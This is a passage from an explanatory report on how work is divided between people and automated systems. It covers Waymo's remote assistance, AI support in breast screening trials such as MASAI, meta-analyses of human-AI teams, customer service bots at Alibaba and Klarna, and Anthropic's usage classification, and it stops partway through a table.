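Waymo's main technical fix was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert. This makes sense because a company cannot keep ten times its usual staff waiting for a rare emergency. But the fix covers only a problem Waymo has already had. In July 2026, Waymo had a different problem when several of its cars ran out of battery in heavy Fourth of July traffic and had to be towed, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026).

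### What critics want to change

Markey's office objects in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that none of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help, which makes it hard to judge how independent the vehicles are. In its letter, Waymo calls the data a trade secret and says that the raw number of requests reveals little, since the computer resolves most of them itself. It adds that requests per mile have fallen materially. This answers part of the objection, but Waymo could publish the number of requests that a worker had to answer, which would show how much the cars rely on people and how large a surge the staff could handle.

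About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey considers this a safety and security risk, and notes that their one-way connection delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and that only US staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies. The longer delay matters little for giving advice, but knowledge of American traffic law matters more because the workers' job is to interpret the scene for the car.

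All the companies also say that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. Markey's office cites a case in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the vehicle incorrect information. US accident investigators described the incident in March 2026. A computer can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it has requested help because it was unsure.

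In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a person who supplies even one necessary input could count as a driver. On this view, a Waymo that asks for help arguably becomes, for a few tens of seconds, a driver-assistance system, which needs a responsible human. Waymo responds that its computer does all the driving. In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote staff against an industry definition that separates assistance from driving. The audit supports Waymo's description of the work, but an industry definition doesn't settle who is legally responsible when a remote worker's advice is wrong.

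Cities are more concerned about cars that nobody can move. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, a deputy fire chief said that crews cannot always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they get through, remote workers sometimes cannot move the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo apologized for the communication failures and said it had improved its emergency staffing. Waymo would not say by how much, or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" alerts directly into its software. The day before the hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

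Since July 2026, California law has required operators to staff a phone line that connects emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco wants state regulators to also require companies to have emergency plans and test them with local agencies, with stricter rules for larger fleets. At February's ratio of workers to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 remote workers on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer workers per car as its computer improves. That would save money on ordinary days but leave fewer people to respond when thousands of cars meet the same unfamiliar problem at once.

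## Reading mammograms and other scans

A robotaxi company can assign one remote worker to dozens of cars because the computer drives and people only help. Breast screening in Europe, by contrast, started with two doctors checking every image. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, are now testing how much of that checking a computer can do.

### Two readers for every mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again and decide together. German programmes require the two readings to be independent, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist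 can see what the first one concluded.

The second reading finds cancers that the first one misses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed about 258,000 Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers that doctors confirmed within two years, while the full procedure with two readers caught 73.9%. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was practically the same in both cases.

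But double reading takes a lot of work to find very few cancers. Radiologists detect about five for every 1,000 women screened, so they spend most of their time on normal images. Many countries are also short of radiologists. Even two readers miss some visible cancers. When researchers looked back at *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, 20% to 30% had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

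One way to apply the 1978 scheme is to define the task as judging one woman's images, from the first look to the decision whether to recall her. Two radiologists share that task even if one reads the images an hour after the other, because neither hands the case over and both opinions count.

### Four ways to add a computer

The simplest addition is software that extends what the radiologist can do by marking suspicious spots for a second look. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a test in which marks and scores raised the share of cancers that radiologists caught from 83% to 86%. The radiologists also cleared slightly more of the healthy women and took no longer. Older marking software raised too many false alarms to justify its use in screening, but newer software seems to do better. In AI-STREAM, a South Korean study where one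 radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly changing the number of recalls, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

A computer can also sort the scans by risk, so that radiologists spend more time on the suspicious ones. This is partitioning, because the computer ranks the scans and radiologists read them.

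Third, the computer can replace the second reader. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, compared several combinations of readers on the same women's scans. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the statistical standard for being no worse than double reading.

Finally, the computer can act as back-up by checking scans that radiologists have already cleared. ScreenTrustCAD tested this too, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any scan above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus AI did better than the conventional procedure. But this back-up saves no reading time, whereas replacing the second reader saves nearly half of it.

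### The MASAI trial

The largest randomized test of AI in cancer screening combined several of these roles. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, 105,934 women attended screening at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned half of them to standard double reading and half to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

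Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. An examination that scores 1 to 9 goes to one radiologist. One that scores 10 goes to two.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images without any marks.
4. If the score is 8 or more, the radiologist then switches on the marks around suspicious spots and looks again.
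5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the instruction was to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The score separated the women very effectively. The trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, gives these results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

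| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years and published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues.

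| Result | With AI | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody measured the hours they spent, so the 44% reduction refers only to the number of readings.

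The result for interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as a reduction, but it could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was only large enough to meet its main aim, which was to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than double reading.

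The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, so most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later or, in some cases, never. Screening is meant to find cancers early, but it leads to unnecessary treatment when it finds one that would never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found mostly small invasive tumours among the extra cancers, and no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless. The next rounds of screening should show whether the AI group has fewer advanced cancers.

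### Which part of the procedure helped

The MASAI procedure mixes trading and sharing. When an examination scored 1 to 7, the computer replaced the second reader, and the remaining radiologist got no marks. When it scored 8 or 9, the computer replaced the second reader and also gave the remaining radiologist marks. When it scored 10, two radiologists still read it, and the computer's marks extended what they could see. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* likewise describes Transpara's sorting as replacing one of the two radiologists on low-score scans.

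The sorting explains the reduction in readings. One reading for each of the 53,043 women, a second for the 3,800 who scored 10, and two for each of the 2,023 consensus meetings add up to 60,889, which is within 1% of the actual number.

The extra cancers are harder to explain. Removing a second reader cannot by itself reveal a cancer, and an older review that Lång and colleagues cite found that double reading catches 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Something else must have more than made up for this loss. The marks may have helped, and so may the score, which the radiologists saw before they started. Someone who knows that one in 14 of the next scans will show a cancer may look harder than someone who expects one in 200. Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to produce this effect. The instruction to recall the riskiest 1% may also have helped, although the radiologists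 recalled only 39% of those women.

The trial had only two groups, so it cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would need at least two more groups, one in which the computer sorted the scans without marking them, and one in which it marked them but two radiologists still read every scan. The South Korean result suggests that AI support can raise detection without changing the number of readers, but it comes from a different population and procedure, and the gain was about half as large. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using it, because the three studies addressed different questions.

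MASAI also tested one AI system, in the version available in 2021, with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The results might differ with newer software or less experienced radiologists.

### How radiologists use a prediction

In MASAI, radiologists with AI support did better than those without it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in an experiment with chest X-rays, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past cases from a pool of 324 patients at Stanford University's hospital. The AI was a 2019 system trained on about 250,000 X-rays, so the experiment is better evidence about people than about current AI.

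Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI had not seen. For each possible finding, radiologists estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

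The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they took about 4% longer and moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The clinical history improved their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average hid two effects that cancelled out. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that the patient did not have a condition, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The fitted model is roughly:

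new odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

Someone who combined two independent pieces of evidence correctly would use 1 for both exponents. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a prediction that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it. If this is entirely new evidence, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the AI has only picked up the same shadow that the radiologist already considered, the chance should stay at 20%. The formula gives about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

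This helps to explain why uncertain predictions did harm. A prediction as low as 30% is still well above the usual rate for a rare condition, so it led radiologists to raise their estimates of the probability of disease even when they had good reasons to think the patient was healthy.

Other experiments have found overtrust, the opposite problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience protected them only partly. Radiologists can rely on AI too much or too little, so a general instruction to trust it more, or to trust it less, would fix only one of these problems.

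Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to calculate who should judge each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They assumed a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should judge nearly every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should judge about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. Very few cases were best judged by a radiologist with AI help.

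This policy comes from a calculation, and nobody has tried it on patients. It also considers one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist looks for many at once. But the main result comes directly from the experiment. The AI alone did better than radiologists using its predictions, even where those predictions improved their judgment most. Radiologists did better without the AI when it was unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since urged hospitals to consider a "division of labor" in place of AI assistance, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

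### Passing on the uncertain cases

Dividing the cases this way requires a rule for which ones the AI should pass to a person. The simplest rule uses two cut-off points. The AI clears the scan if its estimated probability of disease is very low and recalls the patient if the probability is very high. Everything in between goes to a radiologist. A better rule also accounts for how well radiologists do on each kind of case, because there is no point in passing on a scan that is even harder for them than for the AI.

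In an example with invented numbers, a hospital has 1,000 scans and knows from past cases how many mistakes the AI and its radiologists would make on each group of scans.

| AI's estimate | Scans | Mistakes by the AI | Mistakes by a radiologist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certainly normal | 700 | 7 | 28 |
| Unsure | 250 | 60 | 40 |
| Almost certainly disease | 50 | 3 | 5 |
| All scans | 1,000 | 70 | 73 |

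The AI and the radiologist are about equally good overall. But if the AI keeps the cases it is confident about and passes the other 250 to the radiologist, together they make 50 mistakes (7 + 40 + 3), and the radiologist reads only a quarter of the scans.

Passing the 250 scans to the radiologist costs $2,500 at $10 a reading and prevents 20 mistakes, so it is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $125. A real rule would also need separate costs for missed cancers and false alarms. Judging by their decisions in the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

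In the 1978 scheme this is trading, because the computer replaces the person on some cases and hands back the rest. Like a Waymo's request for help, it works only if the AI is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. In the example, no person sees the seven scans the AI wrongly clears. If a new X-ray machine or an unusual kind of tumour made the AI confidently wrong more often, the radiologists would not find out from the scans they read. A hospital can reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of the cleared scans. People may also judge differently when they know they are getting only the hard cases, so their past mistake rates may no longer apply.

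MASAI's results give a rough idea of what such a rule could do for breast screening, though the trial did not test it. If the AI had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7 in the trial's first report, radiologists would have had about 30,000 fewer scans to read, which is two-thirds of their remaining work. Screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers, but the other 238 are still more than the 203 that double reading found in a group of the same size. Radiologists also recall some women because of a lump or another symptom that the woman reports, which a system that scores only images would not take into account.

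### Does the combination beat the better of the two?

Radiology is one example of the more general question of when it helps to combine people with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

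| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
| --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. When the task was creating content, the combination's performance did not differ significantly from that of the better of the two, and the comparison was significantly more favorable to the combination than when the task was making decisions.

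In one of the experiments, for example, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers with 69%. With pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to be conclusive. The review therefore provides evidence mainly about AI that advises a person, and little about partitioning or trading tasks.

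The comparison is also demanding, because a hospital may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better. Picking whichever scored higher in an experiment also slightly overstates how good the winner is, since part of a high score can be luck. Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure when rare mistakes do great harm. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a person may be worth including just to catch those mistakes.

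Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in a single session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the person and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.3, though the uncertainty interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between them could explain these results. Still, the argument fits MASAI, where radiologists learned the results for the women they recalled. The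 advantage in cancer detection rose from 20% in the first report to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that learning may be one reason for the increase.

The AI in these experiments is now old, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer research has not confirmed that trend. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. That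 supports partitioning, but the researchers warn that those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Studies of doctors who use language models have found similar results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 experiment in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed later studies and found that doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

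The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from a different arrangement, in which they judge a case separately and a formula merges their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or AI systems, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Nobody had to decide how far to trust the AI, the step that went wrong in the chest X-ray experiment. A screening programme uses a similar arrangement when the AI reads scans independently and a consensus meeting settles disagreements, as in ScreenTrustCAD.

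### What screening programmes and hospitals use now

In routine screening, a radiologist still normally reads every mammogram, and double reading remains the European standard. Some large programmes have added AI, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives results from two of them. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' reading workload fell by about a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gains, but the gains are similar in size to MASAI's.

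Hospitals mostly use AI to aid a radiologist, who makes the decision. Agarwal and colleagues note that the tools US regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically play a supporting role. For example, the version of Transpara in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* labels each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk and marks up to two suspicious findings on each image.

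Radiologists and AI therefore usually share the task, with the AI extending the radiologist. Programmes that use AI to cut the number of readings also trade some second readings to it. Letting AI clear scans alone would save much more work, but Lång and colleagues consider this legally and ethically uncertain, whereas leaving the final decision to a radiologist satisfies existing rules. Gommers told ecancer that MASAI "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist read every scan.

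That radiologist may not check the scans independently of the AI. Lång and colleagues warn that people may rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe. A radiologist who reads 5,000 low-risk scans for each cancer has little reason to expect one in the next scan, and there is no longer a second reader to catch what the first one misses.

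## Customer service: suggestions for staff or a bot that answers

Many companies let a bot deal with some customers alone, while others keep a person in every chat and have AI suggest replies. Researchers have tested both arrangements on live chats. In both, the task is to solve one customer's problem, from the first message to the last.

### Suggested replies at a software company

The best-known evidence on suggestions comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 support workers at a large American firm that sells business software. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of which workers spent finding out what was wrong.

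The tool used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The tool's makers trained the model further on past chats and gave extra weight to chats handled by the best workers. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and links to technical documents. The worker could send, edit or ignore a suggestion, and the customer saw only what the worker sent.

The firm introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, and managers sent members of the same team at different times to avoid disrupting the service. In the average team, 5% of workers had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare workers who had just received it with those who were still waiting. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a true experiment. However, a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

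Workers resolved 15% more problems an hour with the tool, an increase of 0.30 on an average of 1.97. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the gain at 14% in their 2023 draft. Almost all of the gain came from working faster. The share of chats that ended with the problem solved was already 82% and rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

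Novices gained much more than the average worker. The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth did not speed up measurably and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. This is probably because the tool passes on the habits of the best workers, who therefore have little to learn from it.

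Some of this learning seems to last. When the tool broke down, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, provided they had usually followed its suggestions. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimate is rough. But the result is the opposite of what Bainbridge feared for operators who only watch, plausibly because these workers still handled every chat themselves.

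A tool that gives staff suggestions counts as sharing under Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 wording. It extends novices, who achieve more than they could alone, but mostly relieves experts of some typing. Abbink and colleagues' narrower definition excludes it because the tool only gives advice. Workers followed only 38% of the suggestions.

### A randomized test at Alibaba

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new support workers an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Their chats became 1.1% shorter, and their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem just as often.

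The effects are small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant had roughly four times the effect of having access to it. Workers sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. When they sent one unchanged, the computer wrote the message and the person only approved it, which is close to level 5 on the ten-level scale.

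When the workers with the best ratings used the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers had to come back. Alibaba's workers handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away in other chats when they used the assistant, which probably interrupted conversations they would otherwise have handled well. Both studies suggest giving the tool to new workers first and monitoring how it affects the best ones.

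Newer tools also carry out steps for the worker. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a request. The adviser still runs the conversation but trades the clerical work to the computer. The company itself reported the 64% reduction in handling time.

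### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the usual example of a business whose bot answers customers itself. In February 2024, Klarna reported that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and satisfied customers as well as people did. It also reported that repeat inquiries fell by 25% and that customers finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

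Comparing 2 minutes with 11 is probably unfair to the staff, because a bot tends to get the easy questions, which a person would also answer quickly. The figure of 700 staff is also hard to interpret. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 people. That is possible only if each person handles almost four chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included waiting time.

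In the filing for its stock market listing, Klarna put the assistant's savings for 2024 at $39 million. It said the assistant was by then doing the work of more than 800 staff, so the saving was less than $49,000 per worker. The Information called Klarna's savings from AI "pitifully small" given how loudly its executives had talked about them.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". According to the full interview, which appears in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), Klarna was trying out a new kind of remote support job, with two people in it so far. It hoped that such workers would eventually replace the few thousand it used through outside contractors. Siemiatkowski still expected the company's own workforce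 to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. This was less of a reversal than headlines such as *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) suggested.

Klarna had never stopped using people for customer service. When the assistant launched, Direct Selling News reported that customers could still choose a live worker. In 2025, Klarna promised to always offer that choice and to invest in the quality of its human service. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports that Siemiatkowski soon clarified the comments.

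A company can avoid Klarna's mistake by deciding beforehand how much quality it will give up to save money. *Selling in the Wild* sets such a limit in its plan for comparing an AI sales agent with 59 live-chat staff. The AI counts as good enough only if the data rule out a drop of more than a tenth in the share of engaged visitors it converts.

Siemiatkowski said in November 2025 that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Klarna (2026) reported in February that its company-wide headcount had fallen by 49% since 2022. Miller (2026) writes in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, a brief market commentary, that AI takes about two-thirds of inquiries and contractors take the rest. If that is right, the assistant's share has barely changed since its first month, although language models have improved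 greatly. The "Klarna AI-assistant" in Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) appears to be a separate shopping assistant.

### How a chat returns to a person

When a bot answers, it replaces the worker, and it hands the task back when it passes the customer to staff. Unlike a Waymo remote worker, the support worker then usually takes over the whole conversation.

Three rules commonly trigger the handback:

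- **The customer asks for a person.** This works only if customers can find the option and the bot doesn't keep talking them out of it.
- **The bot's confidence is low.** The bot passes on the chats it is unsure about, as an AI can with scans, and likewise misses those where it is confident and wrong.
- **The subject is forbidden.** A company may send every suspected fraud or legal threat to staff, however confident the bot is. Someone has to think of the subject in advance.

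The worker also needs to know what has happened so far. Suppose a customer tells a bot that a lamp arrived broken, gives the order number and sends a photo, and the bot promises a refund. If the worker receives only the customer's name, the customer has to start again. The worker may ask for the same photo, or offer a replacement that contradicts the promise. SUPERMAN's mismatched arms caused the same problem, because there too a person had to take over from a position the machine had reached.

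Passing on the full transcript solves most of this, but the worker has to read it while an already impatient customer waits. A summary is quicker to read, but if the bot writes it, the worker depends on the bot's account of a problem the bot may have misinterpreted.

### What happened when Alibaba's bot took over

A second experiment on Taobao tested a bot with a human back-up. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, compared 302 workers who had the bot with 345 who did not, over 17 days in August 2024. A simpler chatbot had already dealt with the easiest questions. Of the remaining chats, about 6% were standard enough for the new bot to attempt. A worker supervised each of these while handling other customers unaided, and could take over at any time. Workers could see the bot's conversation, so they had the context available when they took over.

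Chats that suited the bot were about 15% shorter for the workers who had it, and customers came back about as often. But the average rating fell by 0.41 points out of five, ten times the gain from suggestions in the earlier experiment. Wang and colleagues then split the bot's 11,069 chats by how they went, and matched each with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of bot's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
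| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bot finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |
| System flagged a problem beyond the bot | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| System flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | −0.93 |

The table gives lengths as percentages, converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. Wang and colleagues read the estimates directly as percentages, which makes little difference for small changes but overstates a 48% reduction as 65%.

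Handbacks went worst with frustrated customers, but there were too few of these chats to explain most of the drop in ratings. Multiplying each change by its share of the chats shows that about two-thirds of the drop came from chats the bot finished alone. Customers did not come back more often after the bot-only chats, so the bot had probably solved their problems about as well as a person would have. They still rated it lower, perhaps because of how it wrote, as Wang and colleagues suggest. A company that looked only at ratings would think the bot was failing to solve problems, and it would miss the drop in ratings if it counted only solved problems.

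When the bot couldn't solve a problem, workers rescued the chat, though this took some extra time. When customers were frustrated, the system usually alerted workers late, after the bot had done more than half of the talking. Inagaki's measurement-based rules have the same weakness. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative acted earlier and had better results.

Part of the difference may come from the customers. Some who lost patience with the bot might have been unhappy with anyone, and matching cannot identify which customers in the human-run chats would have reacted to a bot the same way. But workers also put in less effort after these late alarms. They sent about nine messages, compared with ten in the other handbacks, and were less active in proposing solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little hope of recovery. Pay may also have contributed, because Alibaba paid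 for these chats by volume, without the quality bonus that applied to ordinary chats.

Alibaba's bot finished 35% of chats alone, but this figure is not comparable with Klarna's two-thirds because Alibaba's customers had already been through a simpler chatbot. The bot also dates from May 2024, and a current one could probably finish more. The two Taobao experiments did not compare suggestions for staff with a bot on the same chats, so they cannot show exactly how much of the gap in ratings comes from letting a bot answer instead of giving staff suggestions.

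### What is left for the staff

The bot improved the chats that workers handled themselves. Workers with the bot switched away from those customers less often, and the customers gave ratings 0.09 points higher. Across all chats, average length fell by about 3% and ratings did not change significantly.

These workers still had plenty of ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues also consider a separate team that would only supervise the bot and take over from it. Such a team might notice customers' frustration sooner. But its members would handle one annoyed customer after another, which could exhaust them, and they would gradually lose touch with ordinary problems. The experiment did not test this arrangement, so the strain is a prediction, though it closely matches Bainbridge's account of operators who handle only the failures.

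Suggestions had the opposite effect at the software firm. Customers wrote more politely to workers who had the tool and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new workers quit. New workers also learned on the easy chats, which a bot takes over first. The tool was trained on chats by the firm's best workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that it will have less new material to train on as those workers increasingly send its suggestions.

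## Chat assistants: what usage records show

A company that deploys a customer service bot decides in advance which chats the bot will answer. With a general chat assistant, each user decides with each request what to hand over, and may ask it to write a whole report, tidy a paragraph or explain a word. The companies that run these assistants keep the conversations, and a few publish statistics on how people use the assistants.

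The series closest to the 1978 scheme is Anthropic's Economic Index. Anthropic is the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and since early 2025 it has used Claude to sort samples of conversations by how the person and the computer divide the work.

### Five patterns of conversation

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*. They took a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat website, all from one week in December 2024, and left out those unrelated to any occupation. A Claude model then classified each remaining conversation by whichever of five patterns described it best. If a conversation contained several patterns, the model chose the most frequent one, and it could answer "None" if the choice was unclear.

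Handa and colleagues group the five patterns into *automation*, in which the AI does the task with little human involvement, and *augmentation*, in which it helps people do more themselves. This table's last column shows each pattern in the terms of the 1978 scheme.

| Pattern | Example | Group | In the 1978 scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Convert a document to another format | Automation | Trading: the computer replaces the person |
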